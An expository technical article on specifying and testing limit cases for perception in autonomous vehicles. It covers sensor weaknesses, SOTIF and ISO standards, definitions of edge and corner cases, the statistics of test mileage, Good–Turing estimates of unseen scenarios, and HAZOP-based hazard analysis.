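# Specifying and testing limit cases for perception in safety-critical autonomous systems

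## What limit cases are and how a perception system can miss them

A perception system consists of the sensors and software that detect, classify and track what surrounds a machine. Cars, drones, underwater vehicles and spacecraft steer, brake or land based on the system's description of their surroundings. A limit case is a scene at or beyond the edge of what the makers designed, trained or tested the system to handle. Engineers also use the terms "edge case" and "corner case", whose definitions vary by field. In a limit case, the system's description can be wrong even though no part has broken, and the machine then acts on the wrong description.

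In a well-known example from 2021, a Tesla Model 3 appeared to detect an endless trail of traffic lights along the motorway while driving behind a lorry loaded with traffic lights, all of them switched off. The owner was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The car was travelling at more than 80 miles per hour, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures.

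### From sensor to brake

Between the camera and the brake the software works in stages, and each stage can lose the scene.

Sensing turns light, laser pulses or radio waves into data. Sensing worked in the Tesla case because the lamps were in plain view, but it fails in other scenes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve real scenes that had caused trouble for automated vehicles. In one, a curtain of water sprayed across the road partly hid a pedestrian dummy, and the perception system failed to detect the dummy.

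In detection, software marks part of the data as an object, and in classification it gives the object a label. The Tesla's software did both, and its label, "traffic light", was correct but too coarse. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, point out that common training datasets do not separate working traffic lights from those a car should disregard. They call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of individually familiar things. The twelve scenes of Loukas and colleagues also include plainer labelling errors, such as train wagons at a level crossing labelled as buses, and red and yellow flags labelled as changing traffic lights.

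Tracking links detections from successive moments into one object with a position and a speed. A correct track would have shown the lamps moving with the lorry. The trail on the Tesla's display suggests that the software instead treated each lamp as fixed to the road and started a new track after the car passed it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how delays in a radar's own processing can also break the continuity that tracking needs, by producing outdated lists of targets.

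Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Errors from earlier stages carry over, so if a wagon has been mislabeled as a bus, the system predicts that it will move like a bus. In the last stage, planning software decides whether to brake.

Accounts of what the Tesla did at that point differ. Loukas and colleagues list premature stops, and Elhafsi and colleagues write that Autopilot disengaged. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, which discusses the video itself, reports that the car never seemed to brake hard. This milder account is better supported, because Elhafsi and colleagues cite Futurism for the event.

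They also rebuilt the scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added others with billboards that pictured stop signs or with objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. Every scene made the simulated car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of a junction or on a motorway. The car used a simple hand-written planner that obeyed any sign or light it detected. The result shows the danger of obeying every correct detection, but it is weak evidence about Tesla's software.

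A pedestrian in a costume causes more difficulty in the earlier stages. The outline no longer resembles the people in the training images, so the software may miss the person or choose the wrong label, and an odd gait makes the person's next movement harder to predict. Waymo (2019), which operates driverless cars, published camera video of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes and said its software recognised that something was strange and drove more cautiously. By 2026 the company was also generating such scenes in simulation, including a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex (Waymo, 2026).

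### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of incoming light. It is the only one of the three main sensors that can read a sign or tell red from green, but its distances have to be estimated from geometry. Its main weakness is its dependence on light. Glare, a low sun, darkness and fog all reduce the contrast the software needs.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light is the distance, and many thousands of these distances make up a three-dimensional point cloud. Lidar works in the dark. Its main weakness is that fog, rain and snow scatter and absorb the pulses. Possenti and colleagues grade fog in their test software using a relation in which the returning intensity is multiplied by exp(−2σ*r*), where *r* is the distance to the object, σ describes how thick the fog is, and the 2 accounts for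 the trip out and back. They define visibility as 3.912/σ, so an object at half the visibility distance returns 2 per cent of the intensity it would return in clear air. They intend the relation for grading severity, not for modelling any real lidar's range. *AD²* (2026) also lists gaps between the scanning layers and poor detection of dark or mirror-like objects as weaknesses.

Radar transmits radio waves and measures the range, speed and angle of whatever reflects them. Its main weakness is coarse detail. Detection also depends on material, since metal returns a strong echo while wood is almost transparent. Reflections that bounce off several surfaces can create "ghost" targets where there is no object. Possenti and colleagues cite work in which water and dust on the radar's cover weakened the signal, so *AD²* overstates radar's reliability when it describes its performance as independent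 of weather. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) is more careful, describing radar as more robust than the other two sensors but limited to coarse geometry.

Because these weaknesses differ between sensors, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) argues for sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' outputs into one estimate. The differences also mean that a limit case for one set of sensors may not be one for another. ARCADE's *Views on definitions of edge cases* (2021), a set of workshop slides from a European Union project, gives the example of cold, in which many lidars of that time began to lose points at around −10 °C and shut down at −20 °C. Fusion would have helped only partly with the lorry. Radar speed measurements could in principle have shown that the lamps were moving, but no sensor measures whether a traffic light is in service.

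### Why a detection threshold trades misses for false alarms

Detection software gives each candidate object a confidence score, *s*. Designers choose a threshold, τ, and the software keeps only candidates with *s* ≥ τ. Two kinds of error follow:

- the miss rate is the probability that *s* < τ when an object is there;
- the false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* ≥ τ when nothing is there.

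Raising the threshold τ increases misses and reduces false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. The scores of real objects overlap with those of shadows, reflections and printed pictures, so no choice of τ eliminates both errors. Changing τ doesn't reduce this overlap, but better sensor data or a better model can.

Both errors can injure people. After a miss the car may drive into something, and after a false alarm it may brake sharply in front of following traffic. The draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes an annex with a worked example of setting an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision.

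A single confidence threshold tends to filter out limit cases, because objects unlike the training data often get low scores. Loukas and colleagues therefore used separate thresholds for ordinary and rare objects, reasoning that a rare object may matter even at lower confidence.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested two conventional monitors, programs that watch a detector and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. One, called SCOD, estimates the detector's uncertainty. The other measures how far an image lies from those of normal drives. With thresholds set so that 5 per cent of ordinary observations raised an alarm, SCOD caught 30 per cent of the staged anomalies and the distance measure caught 48 per cent. At the test's rate of two observations a second, those thresholds produce about six false alarms a minute, far too many for a vehicle to brake at each one. SCOD caught only 13 per cent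 of the anomalies involving billboards with stop signs, because the detector often labelled the pictured sign correctly and with high confidence.

In a separate test, Elhafsi and colleagues measured how well the monitors flagged the detector's own mistakes. SCOD caught 80 per cent of them when false alarms were allowed on roughly half of the correct observations. The two tests had different targets, so the gap between 30 and 80 per cent does not measure the effect of the threshold alone.

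### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Two ISO standards cover different ways a car's electronics can become dangerous. ISO 26262 deals with faults, which are abnormal conditions that can cause a part or system to fail, such as dead pixels in a camera, an ageing laser in a lidar or a crashed sensor driver. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with danger from a system that has not broken. It explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the function is good enough in the first place. The title, usually shortened to SOTIF, also names the standard's goal, the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

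A functional insufficiency can be one of specification or of performance. As an example of the first, ISO (2022) describes an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it in the requirements. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. The lorry is probably a case of insufficient specification, if no requirement covered traffic lights carried as cargo. The dummy behind the spray is a case of insufficient performance.

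The distinction affects the remedy. A spare camera protects against a broken camera, but a working spare of the same type would have recorded the same lamps and passed them to the same software.

Real scenes can involve problems covered by both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Possenti and colleagues class hardware, calibration and embedded-software problems as faults under ISO 26262 and place weather and other outside interference under ISO 21448, though they loosely call both "faults". They also describe combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses and scatters the light. Because the crack is a fault and the damp air is an ordinary driving condition, an analysis under either standard alone could underestimate their combined effect.

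### Triggering conditions and the four scenario areas

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario (a sequence of scenes over time) that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an AEB system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the misidentification, and the insufficiency is the system's low accuracy.

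In ISO's cause-and-effect model, a triggering condition acts through an insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. This behaviour leads to harm only if other people are exposed and nobody regains control in time. In the lorry example, the triggering condition is a set of traffic lights travelling in the camera's view, and the hazardous behaviour would be a stop on the motorway. Injury would also require something like a close-following car and a Tesla driver who did not override the brakes.

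ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a system may meet into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Known safe |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Known unsafe |
| 3 | No | Yes | Unknown unsafe |
| 4 | No | No | Unknown safe |

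SOTIF work aims to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers reduce Area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use, but they must find what is in Area 3 before they can reduce it.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 1. The framework generates layouts, runs a simulated vehicle through each and checks a safety measure, *g*, throughout the run. If *g* falls below zero, the vehicle has violated a safety limit and the framework flags an Area 3 scenario. The scenario moves to Area 2 once engineers have recorded it, and to Area 1 once they have fixed the problem and shown that the risk is acceptable. The paper uses "triggering condition" for the entire scenario, whereas ISO uses it for one condition within the scenario. ISO's narrower meaning is more useful to engineers, who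 need to know which feature of the scene to vary next.

### Operating conditions, automation levels and misuse

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving automation system is designed to function, including roads, speeds, weather and light. A system can leave its ODD in common conditions. In ARCADE's example, the ODD includes light rain but excludes heavy rain. Limit cases can also occur inside the ODD. The lorry, for example, appeared on a motorway, the kind of road on which drivers routinely use Autopilot.

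The levels of driving automation define which parts of the driving are done by the human driver and which by the system. ISO takes them from SAE, an engineering standards body. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 work only within a limited operational design domain (ODD), while Level 5 systems have no such limit.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who steps in when the system cannot cope |
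|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Human | Human |
| 2, partial | Car | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional | Car | Car | Human who is ready to take over |
| 4, high | Car | Car | Car |
| 5, full | Car | Car | Car |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for perception because the system, rather than the driver, becomes responsible for noticing, for example, that a set of traffic lights is being carried as cargo.

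Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour. ISO divides it into two kinds. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour by the system, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its results worse, as when a driver falls asleep while a Level 2 system is steering.

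ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate tampering. The 2021 draft gives the example of a substitute hand placed on the steering wheel to fool the check for a driver's hands. Coverage depends on the driver's intention, so a maker that can predict both a sleeping driver and a false hand has to analyse only the sleeping driver under the standard.

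## Definitions of rarity, and why test mileage cannot find every rare scene

Engineers have no agreed definition of an edge case or a corner case. *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) collects notes from a European workshop whose participants complained that usage differed between communities. This matters in practice because a team cannot count rare scenes, or estimate how many it has yet to encounter, until it decides what counts as one.

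The main definitions of rarity use different criteria. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, asks whether a scene needs special design work. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues sort scenes by where the oddity appears in the sensor data. A 2025 definition from Munich is based on how a scene compares with the software's training data.

### Koopman's edge cases and corner cases

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention before a system can handle it safely. Rarity is relative to the size of the fleet, and an edge case comes up often enough among all the vehicles in service to cause trouble. A situation stops being an edge case once the designers have provided for it.

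In the same work, a corner case is a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers expect each of these conditions, but the combination may be rare. If the vehicle can handle it without special design work, the scene is a corner case but not an edge case. A light haze that a human driver would hardly notice can be an edge case without being a corner case, if it makes the perception system fail.

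Vater and colleagues separate the terms by counting parameters. In their proposal, as described in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), an edge case lies at the boundary of one parameter and a corner case combines several. Vater and colleagues also added "novel" to Koopman's definition to cover things that are new to the roads but not rare, such as e-scooters. Counting parameters is inexact because the count depends on how an engineer describes the scene. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume has one unusual feature if the engineer records an outline, and two if the engineer records height and gait.

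Koopman has since changed his usage. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines edge cases as things that are missing or under-represented in the training data, however common they seem to people. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) makes the same point with a list that includes a standing pedestrian travelling at 20 miles per hour.

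He goes further and argues that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This definition is too broad to be useful. For example, the simulated car of Elhafsi and colleagues stopped on a motorway because its hand-written planner obeyed every sign and light the detector found. Training the detector on more images would not have changed that rule.

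### Sorting cases by level

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues developed a taxonomy with five levels, which run from single pixels to events that unfold over time.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in the raw sensor data | Overexposure across much of an image |
| Domain | The appearance of the whole scene | Fog, or an unfamiliar region |
| Object | A thing of an unfamiliar kind | An unknown animal on the road |
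| Scene | The number or position of familiar things | Traffic lights on the back of a lorry |
| Scenario | The way a situation develops over time | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a car |

The levels make a good checklist because they point to different parts of the perception system, but they do not match the division between the two ISO standards. Dead pixels, which Rahmani and colleagues give as an example at the pixel level, would be a fault under ISO 26262, while fog, at the domain level, falls under ISO 21448.

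A larger weakness is that the taxonomy depends on a person's judgement of what counts as normal driving. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that earlier work in this tradition classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although jams are the normal condition for the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which operate only in them.

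### Defining a corner case by the training data

Schmidt and colleagues replace the examples with a condition on probabilities. (They say "corner case" for any input unlike the training data, which is common in machine learning and much broader than Koopman's meaning.) Let *D* be the training set, made up of sensor inputs *x* and their labels *y*, and let *P* be the distribution of that set. A new input *x̃* with correct label *ỹ* is a corner case if and only if

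*P*(*x̃*, *ỹ*) ≈ 0.

The definition has two special forms:

- In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar appears in an otherwise familiar picture. The label is new, so *P*(*ỹ*) ≈ 0, and so is the part of the image that contains the object, but the image as a whole is ordinary and has *P*(*x̃*) > 0.
- In a covariate corner case, the whole picture looks different while its contents are familiar, so *P*(*x̃*) ≈ 0 and *P*(*ỹ*) > 0.

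Schmidt and colleagues illustrate semantic and covariate corner cases with Cityscapes, a collection of street images that contains no aeroplanes and no bad weather. For a model trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case and a foggy street a covariate one. They match the older taxonomy's pixel and domain levels to covariate cases, and its object and scene levels to semantic cases.

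Under this definition, the set of corner cases depends on the dataset. If the developer adds foggy streets to the training images, fog is no longer a corner case for that model. This helps the developer decide which images to collect, but it also means two manufacturers can disagree about whether the same street is a corner case and both be right. Koopman also warns that retraining to fix an edge case sometimes fails. A scene that the software still mishandles after retraining would no longer count as a corner case, even though it would still be dangerous.

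Applying the condition "≈ 0" also requires a choice of method. If probabilities came only from counting a finite set of images, every image outside the set would have zero probability, so every new photograph would be a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this by estimating how densely the training images fill the space around a new one. For one of their covariate tests, a neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and the software measures the distance from the new image's list to that of its 50th-nearest training image. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the image counts as unusual. The result therefore depends on the network and the threshold as well as the data.

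It is unclear whether the lorry from 2021 is a corner case under this definition. If the correct label for the lamps is "traffic light", both the label and the local image are familiar. Schmidt and colleagues say that a known object in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. If the correct label is "cargo", the lamps and the label may each be familiar while the pairing is new. This case would meet the general condition but fit neither of the special forms.

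A child hidden by a parked car is a harder problem. Until the child steps out, the camera records an ordinary street. The training set contains many similar images and labels, so *P*(*x̃*, *ỹ*) is well above zero and nothing marks the image as unusual. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set such scenes aside as "observability" cases, which need information from earlier moments or prior knowledge, such as the rule that children may appear near parked cars. Leaving them out is a serious omission for safety work, because these familiar scenes can be fatal.

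The definition is best suited to screening recorded data automatically, which neither Koopman's wording nor the five levels can do alone. The section on image and sensor datasets of unusual scenes reports how well detectors used for this screening score. The definition cannot replace an analysis of harm, because it includes a strange image of an empty road but excludes a hidden child.

### How far a car must drive without a fatal accident

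However rarity is defined, the most direct way to find rare scenes is to drive until they occur. A short calculation shows how much driving this takes for the rarest and worst outcomes.

If fatal accidents happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the number of accidents in *n* kilometres follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is exp(−λ*n*).

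*The use of edge cases for the development of automated driving* (Vanholme, 2021), a BMW presentation, uses a benchmark of one fatal accident per 226 million km on German roads. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) gives the underlying figures of 726 billion km and 3,206 deaths, so 226 million km is strictly the distance per death. The distance per fatal accident is somewhat longer because some accidents kill several people.

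Now suppose that an automated car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark. Its chance of covering *n* km without a fatal accident is exp(−*n*/226 million). That chance falls to 5 per cent when

*n* = 226 million × ln 20 ≈ 677 million km.

Engineers often round ln 20 (2.996) up to 3, and this "rule of three" gives 678 million km. A car that drives this far without a fatal accident shows with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse than the benchmark. This means that a car that only equalled the benchmark would pass the test one time in 20, and a worse car less often. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular car is safe. At the German average of 13,341 km a year, one driver would take about 50,000 years to cover the distance.

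One fatal accident during the test makes the required distance much longer. The testers must then drive far enough that a car with the benchmark accident rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of one accident or none. For the American rate of one death per 85 million miles, Koopman and colleagues calculated in 2016 that the test requires 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. On the German benchmark, the same multipliers raise the distance from 677 million km to about 1.07 billion after one accident and 1.42 billion after two.

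ISO 21448 also uses this kind of calculation for less severe events. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than these collisions. This limit is strict in one respect, because many unintended stops cause no collision. A Poisson model then converts the limit into a required test distance.

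### Kalra and Paddock's estimates, ten years on

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known version of the argument. If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence *C* is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln *R*. This gives almost the same answer as the Poisson formula when failures are rare. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles for 95% confidence.

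Showing that an autonomous car is better than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock found that if the car's true death rate were 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, testers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. At the time of the study, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

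Fleets have grown since then. Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from more than 220 million three months earlier. That is close to the smallest estimate, 275 million miles. But at roughly 50 million miles a quarter, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

Fleets can now drive the distances needed to measure less severe outcomes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent reduction in injuries, and Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The larger fleet doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's central conclusion, which concerned proof before release, because Waymo gathered its miles while already driving without anyone at the wheel.

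### When the mileage calculation fails

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions, and driving tests routinely break them.

Accidents may not arrive independently or at a constant rate. Every car in a fleet runs the same software with the same defects, so one unusual event can affect many cars at once. A fleet could drive safely for eleven months and then have several accidents in one evening. Koopman and colleagues mention storms, clock changes and novel-looking pedestrians at Halloween as examples of such events.

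The software must also stay unchanged during the test. Developers usually drive, fix what goes wrong and continue driving, a practice that Koopman and colleagues call "fly-fix-fly", after its name in aerospace. A repair can introduce a new defect, so if road testing is the only check for such defects, the distance count must restart at zero after every repair. A company that updates its software every few weeks therefore cannot collect 677 million km on one version.

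Finally, the test roads must represent the roads on which the car will later drive, with the same mix of weather and obstacles. Waymo, for example, uses only pre-mapped urban roads, which analysts see as a limitation (Quartz, 2026). Its record therefore provides little evidence about driving on country lanes.

The human death rate used as a benchmark can also change during a long test. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a test might not match them at the end.

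### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Even if a car satisfied every one of these assumptions, its makers would know only its overall accident rate and would not have a list of the scenes in which it fails. Further driving may not produce such a list, for the reason given in Koopman's heavy-tail argument.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) supposes that a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and that its makers test it for a billion miles. They would record about 1,000 surprises. How much the makers gain from these depends on how many kinds of surprise exist.

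Suppose testers drive a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once every 100 million miles, the testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every 100 billion miles, they see only about 1 per cent of them. Fixing those roughly 1,000 kinds leaves 99,000 and raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million, which makes almost no difference to safety.

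Statisticians call this pattern a "heavy tail" when many events are each very rare but together make up a large share of the risk. Data are needed to establish whether real roads follow it. Koopman's figures are invented for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides.

The arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, but thousands of triggering conditions may expose the same insufficiency. A tracker that correctly registered the movement of lamps on a lorry might also cope with road signs on a trailer and a bicycle on a roof rack. Such repairs would shrink the tail much faster than repairing one kind at a time. However, Koopman and colleagues emphasise that context can change how the car must respond to a familiar object, and nobody knows in advance how far a repair will carry over to other conditions.

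### Estimating the kinds that nobody has seen

The logs in Koopman's two cases contain the same number of surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, nearly every entry has several others like it, whereas with 100,000 kinds almost every entry is unique. A developer can use this difference to estimate how much remains unseen.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If a log contains *n* encounters and *f*₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is *f*₁/*n*. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity being estimated the "missing" probability mass.

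An encounter picked at random from the log would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* entries.

If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected value of *f*₁ is the sum over all kinds of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected probability of meeting a new kind after *n* − 1 encounters. On average, *f*₁/*n* therefore slightly overestimates the probability after *n* encounters, but the difference hardly matters in a long log.

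Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 400 of them are of kinds seen only once. The probability that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is about 400/10,000, or 4 per cent. *STADS* (2018), which applies this method to software testing, takes the inverse of this probability as the expected wait for a discovery, which here is 25 encounters. If the fleet logs one unusual encounter every 1,000 km, it should find a new kind about every 25,000 km.

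The 4 per cent is a total probability, which could consist of 400 unseen kinds at one in 10,000 each or 40,000 kinds at one in a million each. The developer would have a much better chance of finding them all in the first case. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most existing results cover only the total. The total also does not measure harm, since the next new kind may be harmless or fatal.

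### What breaks the Good–Turing estimate

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that the world does not change. If ten cars in one fleet pass the same lorry and each logs it, a kind that should be counted once is counted ten times. This lowers *f*₁ and makes the developer too confident. Moving to a new city has a similar effect, because the old log describes the old streets.

The choice of categories matters even more. Two analysts can apply the formula correctly to the same entries and get estimates of zero and 100 per cent. The first files every entry under "unusual object", so there is only one kind. The second records the colour of the lorry and the number of lamps, and finds that every entry is unique.

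*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates the effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people during 14 activities. Dividing the records by sensor tilt as well as activity raised the number of categories from 14 to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. The share of the data in categories with few examples rose each time. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of the data fell in categories with fewer than five examples.

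Pal and colleagues present that figure as a Good–Turing result, but they computed it from the raw frequencies in their sample, which give zero probability to anything the sample lacks. The figure measures how thinly the recorded data is spread and does not estimate what is missing from it. They do offer a useful extension, weighting each category by the harm an error in it would cause.

A log of encounters also contains only what a person or some software recognised as unusual. A fleet that relied on monitors like those of Elhafsi and colleagues, which missed more than half of the staged anomalies, would leave many of its worst scenes out of the log. If a perception system misses a pedestrian and no incident follows, the log has no record of the miss. The Good–Turing estimate therefore covers only the kinds of scene that the fleet can detect, which are fewer and probably safer than all the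 kinds it encounters.

### Safety arguments that use more than mileage

Developers can draw some conclusions about safety without driving billions of kilometres. Kalra and Paddock called for other methods, including simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but warned that uncertainty would remain.

Vanholme argues that engineers can learn more from a test aimed at an edge case than from ordinary mileage. In his example, a car approaches a stationary object in its lane. Engineers list what makes the object hard to perceive, such as low reflectivity, rain, a curve in the road and an ageing sensor, and test the car with these factors near their extremes. If the car passes, they may be able to skip the easier versions of the scene. Vanholme rightly lists this last step as an open research question, because the inference would be wrong in cases like Koopman's light haze, which looks easy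 but causes a failure.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how the ISO 21448 approach, with its growing catalogue of known scenarios, could in principle reduce the need for billions of test miles. The paper also warns that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even when all the evidence about known hazards is good.

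Simulation makes rare events easy to repeat, and importance sampling (explained in a later section) makes them more frequent in a test while still accounting for their true rate. But testers must first know which events to simulate. Koopman and colleagues argue that simulation does not reduce the number of road miles needed to observe rare events. It does allow ordinary human-driven cars to collect much of that data, which is cheaper and safer than sending out an unproven automated car.

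In work funded by the car-parts maker Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving. They found several promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. Engineers can use targeted tests to see how a car handles a scene they have thought of. Road driving lets them measure how often things go wrong, and it sometimes turns up a scene nobody had imagined.

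For the scenes that both miss, Koopman and colleagues suggest close monitoring after release, so that engineers can respond to a near miss before a similar scene causes a death. This works only if the scenes occur one at a time. On Halloween, for example, a whole fleet may encounter the same new costume before engineers can write a fix.

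## Finding limit cases by structured hazard analysis

A targeted test needs a scene that somebody has already thought of. Structured hazard analysis is a family of methods for thinking of such scenes before any vehicle moves. Experts divide a system into parts, ask fixed questions about each part and write down what could go wrong.

The main methods have different starting points. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) starts from a departure from normal conditions, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part that fails. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to its causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a command, such as "brake", that comes at the wrong time or not at all.

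### HAZOP and the CV-HAZOP checklist

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. Analysts list the parameters of each part of a plant, such as flow or temperature, and combine them with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no flow", for example, they work out what would happen if a pipe ran dry.

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) was the first extensive application of the method to computer vision. The analysts began with a model of how information travels, in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, strikes objects and reaches a camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts a result from the data. The analysts defined a hazard as anything that causes information to be lost along the way, and they recorded each hazard where the loss first occurs.

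They divided this model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They chose 52 parameters to describe the locations, including five for the medium (transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles).

Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in HAZOP. The team added the other ten for space and time, such as "close/remote", "where else" and "faster/slower". Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 pairs. For each pair, the analysts tried to find a meaning, then its consequences, then any resulting hazard. Some pairs made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, with at least three of them covering each location.

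Three of the published entries, slightly reworded, show the form:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The software finds no reliable matches between images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | Its reflections are larger than expected | The software takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
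| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | The software cannot match details in the dark image |

Each entry suggests a way a car could fail to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane. A stereo system finds the same point in images from two cameras and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. The side of a plain white trailer has few distinctive points, so the system may be unable to calculate its distance. The side of a polished tanker may reflect empty road, which the software could mistake for a clear lane. At night, a short exposure may leave an unlit trailer too dark for the system to match any points on it.

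### How well the checklist picks out difficult scenes

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on three collections of stereo images. Six experts first judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo vision and 552 not applicable. They could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in each collection.

| Collection | Image pairs | Hazards found, out of 289 | Share |
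|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, street scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the street collection contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three collections lacked many effects caused by fog and other media, the sensor itself, and several light sources acting together. An algorithm could therefore score well on all three without being tested on most of the listed hazards.

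The experts also outlined the hazardous areas in the images, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. For every combination of algorithm and collection, the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the share in the images as a whole. Boxes of the same size placed at random had error rates close to those of whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the result.

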